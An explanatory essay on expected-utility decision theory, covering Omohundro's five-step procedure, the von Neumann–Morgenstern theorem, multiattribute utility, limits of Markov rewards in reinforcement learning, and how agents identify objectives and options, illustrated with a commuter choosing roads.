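# The Rational Decision Procedure: Goals, Actions, Consequences and Learning

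## The five steps and where they come from

The rational decision procedure is the standard account in economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence of how an agent should decide when outcomes are uncertain. An agent is anything that makes choices, usually a person but also a company, a government or a computer program. The agent decides what it wants, lists its possible actions, predicts the consequences of each, takes the action that best serves its goals, and then updates its beliefs based on what happened. Decision theory, the field that studies such choices, supplies the mathematics. Its central rule is that a rational agent maximises expected utility, which is the average of how good an action's possible results are, weighted by how probable each one is.

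The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, put the sequence into everyday words. He was speaking at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference on the future of AI, about machines that can redesign themselves, and he wanted a theory that would predict their behaviour. His steps run as follows:

1. Set goals, and specify them clearly.
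2. List the possible actions.
3. Trace the consequences of each action, both the immediate ones and those further "down the line".
4. Choose the action that seems most likely to meet the goals, and act.
5. Update the world model, meaning the agent's beliefs about what state the world is in and what each action would lead to, by what the world actually does.

The agent then repeats the steps with better beliefs. "Viewed from a distance, it's just common sense!" Omohundro told his audience, adding that at this level it is hard to see how anyone could do anything different. The procedure seems obvious largely because it is described in everyday words. A person who wants a good career and a happy family has goals, but they are too vague to settle whether she should accept a job abroad. Nor does anyone list every possible action, or trace all the consequences of even one. Decision theorists replace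 the everyday words with exact terms, which show how much the five steps require of an agent.

### Preferences and beliefs

To run the steps, an agent needs a utility function and a probability distribution. The utility function assigns a number to each way things may turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers more strongly. The probability distribution records how likely the agent thinks each possibility is. Omohundro illustrated the utility function with a chess program, which might score each possible future by the total number of games it wins in that future. The program's probability distribution would cover how the next opponent is likely to reply to a given opening.

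Omohundro stressed that an agent holds its beliefs and its utility function separately and uses them in very different ways. One reason is that evidence bears on them differently. A traffic report should change how probable a driver thinks a jam is, but not how much she minds being late. If the two were mixed, wanting a clear road could make her more confident of finding one, and she would base her plans on wishful thinking. Separation also lets a designer change a system's goal without changing its beliefs. Omohundro thought that most AI research concerned beliefs, but that the choice of utility function was the critical issue.

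The separation also matters for criticizing decisions. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz distinguishes how someone should act given her beliefs and goals from whether those beliefs and goals are reasonable. An agent can choose flawlessly on the basis of a silly belief or an ugly goal, since the expected-utility rule covers only the choice.

### Options, states, outcomes and credences

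An option is an action, or a plan of actions, that the agent can choose now. A state is a way the world may be that determines the result of each option. An outcome is a way things may turn out, and its description has to include everything the agent cares about.

This last requirement can reverse a decision, as Schwarz shows with two partners whom the police have arrested and are questioning separately. If both confess, each serves five years. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. If both stay silent, each serves one. A prisoner who cares only about her own sentence does better by confessing, whatever her partner does. If she instead wants to keep the combined sentence down, she does better by staying silent, again whatever her partner does, because the total is eight years rather than ten if he confesses, and two rather than eight if he does not. An analyst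 who included only her own sentence in the outcomes would then wrongly advise her to confess.

In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage combined these pieces by treating an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook making an omelet has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Breaking it straight into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, but ruins the other five if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the other five but leaves a saucer to wash. Throwing it away avoids both problems but wastes the egg if it is good. For Savage, an act's consequences in each state are all that is relevant about it, so two acts with the same consequences in every state are the same act.

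Two kinds of number complete the picture. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability: 1 for certainty that something is so, 0 for certainty that it is not. An agent's credences in the possible states must add up to 1. A utility measures how strongly the agent wants an outcome, and it need not have anything to do with money or self-interest. The expected utility of an option A, which leads to outcome O₁ in state S₁, to O₂ in S₂ and so on, is then

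EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × U(O₁) + Cr(S₂) × U(O₂) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ)

where Cr stands for credence and U for utility.

Schwarz applies the formula to someone who has found a mushroom. Her credence is 0.8 that it is a delicious paddy straw and 0.2 that it is a poisonous death cap. A good meal has utility 1, going hungry −1 and death −100. Eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. Leaving it has an expected utility of −1, since she goes hungry whichever kind it is, so she should leave it. "Expected" is a term from probability theory for a weighted average, as in the expected result of 3.5 for rolling a die. The word is misleading here because nobody who eats the mushroom expects to receive a utility of −19.2.

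The mushroom example also shows that Omohundro worded the fourth step loosely. If the goal is a good meal, eating the mushroom is the action most likely to meet it, because eating succeeds with probability 0.8 and leaving the mushroom never succeeds. Eating is still the wrong choice. "Most likely to meet the goals" agrees with "highest expected utility" when every success has utility 1 and every failure has utility 0, because an action's expected utility then equals its probability of success. When some failures are much worse than others, or some successes are better, the two rules can lead to different choices. The mathematical version that Omohundro goes on to state uses expected utility.

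### The commuter

The example from here on is a commuter who has a meeting this morning and can drive to work by a fast road or a slow one. The fast road is clear with probability 0.7, in which case she arrives early. With probability 0.3 it is jammed, and she is late. The slow road always gets her there on time.

| | Fast road clear (0.7) | Fast road jammed (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the fast road | early (utility 1) | late for the meeting (utility 0) |
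| Take the slow road | on time (utility 0.75) | on time (utility 0.75) |

The 0 for arriving late and the 1 for arriving early only mark the ends of her scale. The 0.75 places arriving on time three quarters of the way from late to early. Decision theorists would find that figure by asking which gambles she would accept in exchange for arriving on time. The table leaves out fuel and scenery because she does not care about them.

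The columns have to be independent of her choice, and they are, because one more car will not jam the road. Schwarz illustrates the mistake of using columns that aren't independent with a student who takes "will pass" and "won't pass" as the states and notices that skipping her studies is more fun in both columns. The student has overlooked that studying affects whether she passes.

### Where the account comes from

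Blaise Pascal used the idea of weighing results by their probabilities in the seventeenth century to argue for a pious life, and Daniel Bernoulli gave it a mathematical form in the eighteenth. The modern account begins with the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 assumed that people act in the way they think most likely to bring about what they want. If so, an observer can infer the strength of a person's beliefs and desires from her choices among gambles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern later likewise used lotteries to measure utility.

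Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theory uses the same formula as Bernoulli's. According to HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, the new part was the attempt to derive this formula from axioms about a person's preferences among lotteries. Someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as on a roulette wheel. Most decisions are more like betting on horses, where nobody knows the true odds and well-informed people disagree. Savage extended the theory to such cases. He took his view of probability as an individual's degree of confidence mainly from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, and his theory of utility from von Neumann and Morgenstern. In his system, both probabilities and utilities are derived from the agent's own preferences. In 1963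 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified the approach by letting the agent bet on horse races whose prizes are tickets for a roulette wheel. This allowed them to use axioms that HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* calls "merely analogues" of the earlier ones.

The account reached computer science as the "rational agent" in Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), which became the field's leading textbook. For every possible sequence of perceptions, an ideal rational agent takes the action expected to maximise its performance measure, given that evidence and whatever knowledge its designers built in. Savage's utilities belong to the person deciding, but in the textbook an outside observer sets the performance measure, so someone else can perform the first of the five steps for the agent. The agent need not contain any representation of the measure.

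### A procedure, a standard or a description

People may mean any of three things by this account, and an argument that refutes one may not apply to the others.

Taken as a procedure, the steps are instructions that the commuter carries out at her front door. She fills in the table, multiplies, adds and drives off. Some machines do something close to this. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, gives the example of Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Each interception takes two missiles at $50,000 apiece, and many incoming rockets are cheap, inaccurate and headed for an empty field, so the control system has to weigh the expected harm from a rocket against the expected cost of shooting it down. He grants that in most environments the exact calculation takes too much computation and a machine can only approximate it.

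Carried to its logical extreme, Savage's theory would require a person to consider every conceivable plan for the rest of her life, in every detail and for every possible state of the world, and choose one now. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and said it was beyond human power even for a picnic or a game of chess. He proposed applying the theory to small, artificially simplified worlds instead, such as the one with the six eggs, but admitted that he had no rule for choosing them.

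The second meaning is a standard of choice, which tests whether an action is rational regardless of how the agent arrives at it. Schwarz defends this reading, writing that the expected-utility principle specifies which acts an agent should choose and "nothing about the internal processes that lead to these choices". A commuter who takes the better road out of habit meets the standard. A musician who stopped mid-performance to compute the expected utility of every possible next note would probably fail it, because the computing would disrupt her playing. Russell and Norvig make a similar point with a pocket calculator. The ideal behaviour of its square-root key can be described by a vast table pairing each number with its root, but a few lines of code produce the right answers without storing the table.

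Moral philosophers make the same distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. Act utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing. Many add that a person who tried to calculate wellbeing before every action would often produce less of it, and so should usually decide in some other way.

The standard depends on what the agent had reason to believe, not on luck. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door falling from an airliner. He was unlucky, but his decision was rational. A rational choice can even be certain not to turn out best. In a case Schwarz uses, rising water has trapped ten miners in one of two shafts, and a rescuer has enough sandbags to block only one. If she blocks the right shaft, all ten live. If she blocks the wrong one, all ten die, and if she blocks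 neither, one dies. If the shafts are equally likely and each survivor counts for 1, blocking either shaft has an expected utility of 5 and blocking neither has 9. The rescuer should block neither, although she knows that some other choice would have saved everyone.

Finally, the account can be used to describe how real agents behave. Economists call such an agent *Homo economicus*, a name Omohundro found ironic because he thought it a poor model of people. He expected it to fit AI systems much better, because self-improving machines would remove their own irrationalities. Schwarz illustrates the poor fit with people by imagining an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that most people know, so an agent who met the theory's conditions would be certain of it at once and collect the money. Savage had conceded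 in a footnote that the person in his theory could never be uncertain about such mathematics. He meant his principles as a standard rather than a description of real people, and he asked readers to test them by considering "how you would react if you noticed yourself violating them".

If a psychologist shows that drivers pick their route without any arithmetic, this refutes a claim about how drivers think. It does not refute the standard, because habit may have led them to the road with the higher expected utility. A proof that the calculation would take centuries would likewise count against the procedure but not the standard. Schwarz raises the objection that an agent who reliably picks the best option without calculating would seem to need extraordinary luck. Part of his answer is that an ideal agent does not need to calculate, since she is already certain of everything her evidence entails.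 Commuters are not ideal agents, so for them he points to habits, plans and rules of thumb, which take little effort to follow and may well pick out the best option most of the time. Whether they do depends on the particular habits and roads, and cannot be settled from the definition of expected utility.

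## Goals and how they become a utility function

In everyday speech a goal is a condition that an outcome either meets or fails to meet. If the commuter's goal is not to be late, she should take the slow road, even if the fast road were clear on 99 mornings out of 100. If her goal is to arrive early, she should take the fast road, however bad it would be to arrive late, because the slow road never gets her there early. Her choice depends entirely on where she draws the line between success and failure. As with the mushroom, a bare goal ignores how good or bad the outcomes on either side of that line are.

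*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a small grid on which a program has to reach a target square and avoid a fire. The goal of reaching the target as quickly as possible identifies the best behaviour, but it does not distinguish a program that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves its starting square.

The missile-defence system that Omohundro describes needs more than the yes-or-no goal of preventing incoming missiles from causing harm. Interceptors sometimes miss, so no action guarantees success, and not every rocket is worth the $100,000 that an interception costs. When several rockets arrive at once, the system also has to decide which to ignore. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rocket does $5 million of damage if it hits a building and that an interception stops it nine times out of ten. Firing then saves an expected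 $4.5 million times the probability that the rocket would hit, which exceeds the cost once that probability is above about 2.2%. To apply this rule, the designers have to put all the harm, including deaths, on the same scale as the price of interceptors, and a utility function provides such a scale.

### From preferences to numbers

Decision theorists build the scale from comparisons. An agent weakly prefers A to B if it considers A at least as good as B, and it is indifferent if it weakly prefers each to the other. Its preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, it weakly prefers at least one to the other. They are transitive if, whenever it weakly prefers A to B and B to C, it also weakly prefers A to C. Complete and transitive preferences rank a finite set of outcomes from worst to best, possibly with ties, so each outcome can be given a number that matches its rank. The Stanford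 Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a theorem that also holds in reverse, so any preferences that numbers can represent in this way are complete and transitive.

Transitivity is less obvious when each comparison depends on a different feature. Suppose a buyer compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and C and A by beauty. She may then prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that there is no reason why preferences should be transitive in such cases. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described car can't depend on which other car the buyer compares it with. If the comparison does change something she cares about, the change belongs in the description of the outcome. This reply protects transitivity, but the more an analyst may add to the descriptions, the fewer real choices could count as violations. Other defenders of transitivity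 argue that a trader could extract money from anyone with circular preferences.

Ordinal utilities are numbers that record only an order, and they are not enough for choices under uncertainty. The commuter prefers arriving early to arriving on time, and arriving on time to arriving late. The numbers 1, 0.75 and 0 fit that order, but so do 1, 0.5 and 0. With the first set, the slow road is worth 0.75 and the fast road 0.7, so she should take the slow road. With the second, the slow road is worth only 0.5, so she should take the fast road.

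Lotteries supply the missing information, because the risk a person would accept in place of a middling outcome shows how good that outcome is for her. The commuter might have to choose between arriving on time for certain and a gamble in which she arrives early with probability p and late otherwise. She takes the gamble if p is close to 1, refuses it if p is close to 0, and is indifferent at p = 0.75. If arriving late has a utility of 0 and arriving early has a utility of 1, the gamble at p = 0.75 has an expected utility of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, so arriving on time must also have a utility of 0.75. The fast road is a gamble of this kind with p = 0.7, just below the 0.75 she requires. If a new lane raised the chance of a clear road to 0.8, she should switch.

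### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

This measurement assumes that the commuter values a gamble at its expected utility, which is the rule that needs support. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced the assumption with four axioms about preferences among lotteries. A lottery's prizes may be outcomes or other lotteries.

1. Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, the agent weakly prefers A to B or B to A.
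2. Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C, it weakly prefers A to C.
3. Continuity: if the agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C, there is a probability p at which it is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
4. Independence: the agent weakly prefers A to B if and only if it weakly prefers a lottery between A and any C to a lottery between B and C with the same (non-zero) chance of A as of B.

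Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility as the second.

The core of the proof repeats the commuter's measurement for every outcome. The best outcome is assigned utility 1 and the worst 0. Continuity implies that each outcome O has a probability u(O) at which the agent is indifferent between O and a gamble that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. Independence implies that replacing each prize in a lottery with its equivalent gamble makes the lottery neither better nor worse. After these replacements, only the best and worst outcomes remain as prizes, and the overall chance of the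 best is p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …, which is the expected utility of the original lottery. The axioms imply that a higher chance of the best outcome is better, so the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. The argument also assumes that the agent cares only about the overall probabilities, not about how many stages a lottery has.

Continuity implies that some small enough chance of death is worth accepting for $10. Many people deny this when asked, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Independence is harder to defend. It seems compelling in the abstract, because the agent will receive only one of the prizes and the others should not affect how good that one is. But many people violate it in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, and they do not seem irrational.

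The utility function in the theorem is unique up to positive linear transformation. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a transformation of this kind, with a = 9/5 and b = 32. Multiplying the commuter's utilities by 4 and adding 1 gives late 1, on time 4 and early 5. The fast road is then worth 3.8 and the slow road 4, so she still chooses the slow road.

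A statement about utilities is meaningful only if such a change does not affect whether it is true. We can say that the step from late to on time matters three times as much to her as the step from on time to early, but not that one outcome is twice as good as another, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Utilities on their own also cannot be compared between people. A colleague might have the same utilities even if he would lose his job for being late and she would only be embarrassed. An employer who wanted to add up the staff's utilities would also need a way to put them on a common scale.

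The theorem also leaves open what utility is. Until the early twentieth century, most writers took it to be a psychological quantity, often pleasure minus pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) distinguishes realists, who hold that the numbers correspond to something real, such as strength of desire, from formalists, who regard them as a convenient way to represent preferences. On the formalist view, explaining the commuter's choice by its higher expected utility is misleading, because the number only summarises what she prefers. The engineer of a missile-defence system, by contrast, can write the utility function first and then build a machine that acts on it.

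### Outcomes the agent cannot rank

Many philosophers reject completeness as a requirement of rationality. Someone choosing between a career in the army and one in the priesthood may prefer neither, without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher army salary should make the army preferable, and often it doesn't. Treating the two careers as equally good would therefore violate transitivity, because the priesthood would be exactly as good as the army at both salaries, even though the army is better at the higher salary than at the lower one.

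The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that utility functions can still be used when preferences have gaps of this kind. If the person's other preferences are consistent, at least one utility function gives a higher expected utility to whichever option she strictly prefers. An analyst can then represent her by the set of all utility functions that fit. Suppose the commuter can say only that the utility of arriving on time is between 0.6 and 0.8. When the fast road is clear with probability 0.7, some of these functions give the fast road the higher expected utility and others the slow one, so she has no settled preference. If the probability rises to 0.85, all of them rank the fast road higher, so she prefers it despite the gap.

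Theorists disagree about what an agent may choose when her utility functions conflict. One rule permits any option that comes out best on at least one function. Aumann suggested permitting any option unless a single alternative beats it on every function. Suppose one function ranks three options A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The first rule excludes B because neither function ranks it first, while Aumann's permits it because neither A nor C beats it on both functions.

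Following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that preferences be coherently extendible. The agent may leave pairs of outcomes unranked, provided that she could rank them without violating transitivity or the other requirements of rationality. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but has never compared A with C, meets this condition because she could add a preference for A over C. If she instead prefers C to A, no further preferences can make her ranking transitive. Requiring only extendibility makes the first step of the procedure much less demanding. The commuter has to rank only enough outcomes to choose a road, and doesn't have to compare the army with the priesthood. Whether others could exploit the gaps in an agent's ranking is a separate dispute.

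### Several aims at once

Some comparisons are hard because the outcomes differ in several respects. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz considers a choice between a small, central flat at £800 a month and a larger one in the suburbs at £600. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard work on such choices, builds an overall utility from a separate function for each attribute. The simplest version is additive:

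U(x₁, …, xₙ) = k₁u₁(x₁) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ might be the rent and x₂ the floor area. Each u runs from 0 for the worst level on offer to 1 for the best, and the weights k add up to 1. A weight measures how much it matters to go from the worst level to the best, not how important the attribute is in general. If every flat on offer costs between £790 and £810, even a tenant who is short of money should give rent a small weight.

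An agent who cares about 20 yes-or-no features would need about a million separate utilities to cover every combination. If each feature contributes separately to the total utility, the agent can add the contributions and needs only 40 numbers, as Schwarz calculates in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*.

The additive form assumes additive independence. Suppose the tenant cares about location and parking. One gamble gives her an equal chance of a central flat with parking or a suburban flat without it. Another gives her an equal chance of a central flat without parking or a suburban flat with it. Both offer an even chance of the centre and an even chance of parking, so if utilities add up, she must be indifferent between them. She probably prefers the second, because she would need a car in the suburbs but hardly ever in the centre.

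Utility independence is a weaker assumption: her preferences among gambles on one attribute must not depend on the level of the other. If it holds in both directions, the course notes *Multiattribute Utility Theory* give the formula for two attributes as

U(x₁, x₂) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁(x₁)u₂(x₂)

Suppose a central flat with parking has utility 1, a central flat without parking 0.8, a suburban flat with parking 0.5, and a suburban flat without parking 0. Then k₁ is 0.8, k₂ is 0.5 and the last term has a coefficient of −0.3. Parking adds 0.5 in the suburbs but only 0.2 in the centre, and the two gambles have expected utilities of 0.5 and 0.65. When k₁ and k₂ add up to 1, the last term is zero and the formula is additive again. Keeney's paper *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* derived general formulas of this kind and discussed their use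 as approximations when the assumptions fail.

Some designers would rather set limits than weights. For example, a taxi company might want its self-driving cars to earn as much as possible while using no more than 10 units of energy per trip on average. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that goals with such limits can violate both independence and continuity. Suppose route A earns 5 and uses 10 units, while route B earns 8 and uses 12. The company prefers A, because B breaks the limit. If each is mixed in equal parts with route C, which earns 1 and uses 6, the mixture with A earns 3 and uses 8 on average, and the mixture with B earns 4.5 and uses 9. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the company now prefers the one with B. This reversal violates independence, so no utility function can represent the company's goal under the expected-utility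 rule, even though the goal is clear.

### A whole future as a sum of rewards

An agent that acts many times needs a utility for entire histories, the sequences of what it observes and does. Designers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, usually build this utility from rewards. They assign a number to each step, and the program maximises the expected sum, often with later rewards discounted. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals and purposes fit this pattern. The rewards are normally Markov, which means that each one depends only on the current situation and action.

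Abel and colleagues proved that Markov rewards cannot express some simple tasks. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. If Bob's situation consists only of his position on a grid, she cannot convey "always move in the same direction" with all four directions equally acceptable. She also cannot convey that he should take different actions in two situations when either action is acceptable in either situation.

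Suppose the commuter wants variety, so she is happy to take the fast road in the morning and the slow road in the evening, or the reverse, but dislikes taking the same road twice. Let F and S be the rewards for the fast and slow roads in the morning, and f and s the rewards in the evening. Both varied days must score higher than both repetitive days, so the varied days must also have the higher combined total. But the varied days total (F + s) + (S + f), and the repetitive days total (F + f) + (S + s). These sums are equal, so no choice of rewards can represent her preference.

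Memory solves the problem, because a reward for changing roads would be enough if her situation in the evening included the road she took that morning. Bowling and colleagues point out that rewards can represent any preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, provided that each reward may depend on the whole history. The reward for a step is then the amount by which that step raises the history's utility. However, the agent or its designer would have to remember the whole history and might be unable to compute the rewards.

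They also worked out exactly when Markov rewards suffice. Besides the four axioms, the preferences have to meet a fifth condition: putting the same step t in front of two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1, which depends only on t. When the preferences satisfy all five conditions, and only then, there is a utility function of the form

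u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and h is the rest of the history. The factor can weaken a preference about the future, or erase it, but can never reverse it. The commuter's taste for variety fails the condition, because the road she takes in the morning reverses her preference for the evening.

Strong aversion to risk can also violate this condition. For example, an agent might receive 0 or 1 by chance and then choose 0 or 1 for itself. To keep its total steady, it must choose the opposite of what it received, which requires remembering the first number. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies the practical consequences of such results for tasks that involve risk or several objectives.

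A second kind of counterexample concerns what Bob would do in a situation he never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude it by assuming that two policies, or rules for what to do in every situation, are equally good if they lead to identical histories. This assumption is not trivial, since an employer may well care how a guard would behave in an emergency that never comes.

Many random tasks cannot be expressed as a reward function. Abel and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 random tasks, each defined as a set of acceptable policies, for small environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no matching reward function, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. The tasks people want done are not random, so we can learn little about practice from these proportions. The paper's algorithm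 may be more useful to designers, because it efficiently finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. But the designer has to know which environment the agent will work in, because some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

### Aims that people leave out

None of these methods helps with an objective that nobody thought to include. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how many of their own objectives people can name. In three studies, business students listed every objective that mattered to them in an important decision. They then ticked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of about 30, and matched the ticked items to their own lists. Any ticked item they could not match was an objective they had missed. The first two groups answered about their past choice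 of business school. The third answered about the summer internships they were looking for at the time, and had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through.

| Average per person | School, MBA students (62 people) | School, executive MBA students (70 people) | Internship, MBA students (28 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Named unaided | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
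| Recognised only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

In every group, people failed to name about half of their objectives, including important ones. In the second study, the students ranked their top ten objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had named themselves. About 35% had missed the objective they ranked first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. The internship seekers rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9, compared with 7.4 for those they had named.

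The importance ratings are evidence against the explanation that people tick too many objectives simply because the list is long, particularly since the internship seekers rated a bogus objective that the researchers had added at only 2.9. Keeney found a similar pattern outside the classroom when he interviewed 12 executives about the aims of Seagate Software, a new company. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, which they agreed represented the company's aims, but on average each had mentioned only 36% of them. Bond and colleagues did not measure the quality of decisions, so the research does not show that anyone chose worse because they had missed objectives.

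In a follow-up study, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked students why they had missed so many of their objectives in choosing a poster. About half said they had focused too narrowly, and about a third said they had not thought hard enough. The researchers then compared several remedies in experiments with more important decisions. People listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when the researchers gave them categories to think about, or warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to add more. Showing them a few sample objectives helped less.

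The 2008 studies counted two kinds of aim together. Some students want knowledge for its own sake, while others want it only because it will raise their salary. The second group's utility function should include salary but not knowledge, or it will count the same benefit twice. If these students forgot about knowledge as an aim, their utility function would still be correct, but their decision could be worse, because thinking about the means to an end is one way people come up with things to do.

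## Candidate actions and where they come from

The expected-utility rule ranks the options on a list, and most of decision theory takes the list as given. Suppose a train also runs to the commuter's office. It would get her there a few minutes early, which is worth 0.9 on her scale, but she has never thought of taking it. She compares 0.75 for the slow road with 0.7 for the fast one and takes the slow road. Her arithmetic is correct, but she ends up 0.15 worse off than if she had taken the train. The calculation doesn't show this loss because the table has no row for the train.

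In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) considers the standard theory essentially correct for agents who know all their options and can judge precisely how likely and how desirable the results are. People often meet neither condition. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz describes a shopper who forgets to buy soap and a walker who follows the highway because the nicer route through the park doesn't occur to him. He counts both as mistakes because each person had a better option available and would have preferred it.

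The commuter's case is harder if she has never heard of the train. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) imagines an agent who believes that her options are A and B when they are really A and C. Both B and C have a higher expected utility than A. A theory of what makes sense given her beliefs shouldn't require her to choose C, because she doesn't know she can, or B, because she can't. The shopper who forgets the soap and the newcomer who misses a railway line she knows nothing about both lose out, but we can fairly criticise only the shopper.

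### What can go on the list

Schwarz compares the two main answers with the example of someone who finds a berry on a bush. It may be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. Savage would represent eating it by its consequences: a pleasant snack if it is a blueberry, and poisoning if it is a tutsan berry. For Jeffrey, an option is a proposition that the agent can make true, such as "I eat a berry from this bush". Jeffrey treats states and outcomes as propositions too, so an agent can have credences about how they are connected with her own acts. The expected utility of an option A is then

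EU(A) = Cr(O₁ | A) × U(O₁) + … + Cr(Oₙ | A) × U(Oₙ)

where Cr(O₁ | A) is the credence in outcome O₁ given that she does A. This version copes with the student who wonders whether to study, because her credence that she will pass can be higher given that she studies.

The proposition that describes an option must not include information that the agent lacks. Given "I eat a blueberry", the credence in poisoning is close to zero, so that option could come out best even for someone who is fairly sure that the berry is poisonous. Likewise, "Take the fast road and find it clear" would score a perfect 1 for the commuter. The proposition must also be specific enough to separate the things the agent can do. "I eat something" is too broad because it covers both the berry and a cracker in her bag.

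### Actions that may fail

The formula gives an expected utility for any proposition. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, uses the example of the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. That proposition has a very high expected utility, but nobody can bring it about now.

It isn't enough to list only what the agent is able to do, as Hedden shows with the example of Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She can ford it, look for an easier crossing upstream or turn back. Fording it would be best, and she is able to get across, but the water is fast and mid-thigh deep, and she seriously doubts that she can. Because "ford the creek" means getting across, its expected utility leaves out what would happen if she tried and failed. Under this rule, she should therefore ford the creek despite her doubts. Hedden attributes the definition he refutes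 here to Jeffrey and to the philosopher David Lewis. Schwarz rejects the attribution in *What are our options? (again)*, and one of the passages Hedden quotes supports Schwarz, since Jeffrey there requires that the agent can be sure of making the proposition true.

Hedden concludes that an option has to meet three conditions: the agent can do it, she believes that she can, and anyone with the same beliefs and desires has the same options. The third condition rules out defining options as what the agent knows she can do. Two hikers with the same beliefs and desires may be equally confident that they can cross a creek when only one of them is right. Only she would know that she can cross, so the two would have different options, and neither could tell whether she was the one who knew.

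Hedden argues that decisions meet all three conditions. Whether Jane can decide to ford the creek depends on her own mind, even though the creek may keep her from getting across. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, he holds that a person can decide to do something unless she believes the decision would be ineffective. The commuter's list would then consist of deciding to take the fast road and deciding to take the slow one, and a breakdown in her driveway would be a possible outcome of each.

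Schwarz doubts that this solves the problem, because the ability to make a decision also depends on facts that the agent may not know, such as whether she has the willpower. He also discusses Jeffrey's example of a marksman who, in adjusting his aim to the wind, has voluntary control over thousands of slightly different joint positions. "Decide to shoot at the target" covers all of them, and the marksman would not recognise a description precise enough to tell them apart. Schwarz proposes adding internal labels to the model of the agent, one for each decision she can make, that do not describe the decisions at all.

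### When the agent cannot even try

The philosopher John Pollock had a different objection to evaluating decisions instead of actions. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (2002), he observes that deciding to run for Congress might anger his wife, while actually running might not, because she might get excited about it. The consequences of deciding to run are then a poor guide to whether he should run.

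Pollock mainly criticises "action omnipotence", the assumption that agents can perform whatever action they choose. Suppose someone would enjoy a film more than a book, but can reach the cinema only by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The expected utility of going to the cinema averages over what happens if they go, so the possible strike does not lower it. Decision analysts usually avoid this problem by listing "try to go to the cinema" as the action instead. This works in many cases. For example, Pollock imagines an offer of $10 for wiggling the left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 for wiggling the right one, which is paralysed and may not have recovered by then. Trying to move the right finger is worth $100 times the probability of success, so it is the better choice if that probability is above 0.1.

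Sometimes an agent cannot even try to perform an action. In Pollock's example, he shows you a wooden block, burns it and asks you to paint it red. Nothing you could do would count as trying. If he only fooled you into believing that he had burned it, you still couldn't try, although someone else could paint the block. Since every decision comes before the action, if only by seconds, nobody can be certain of being able to try when the time comes.

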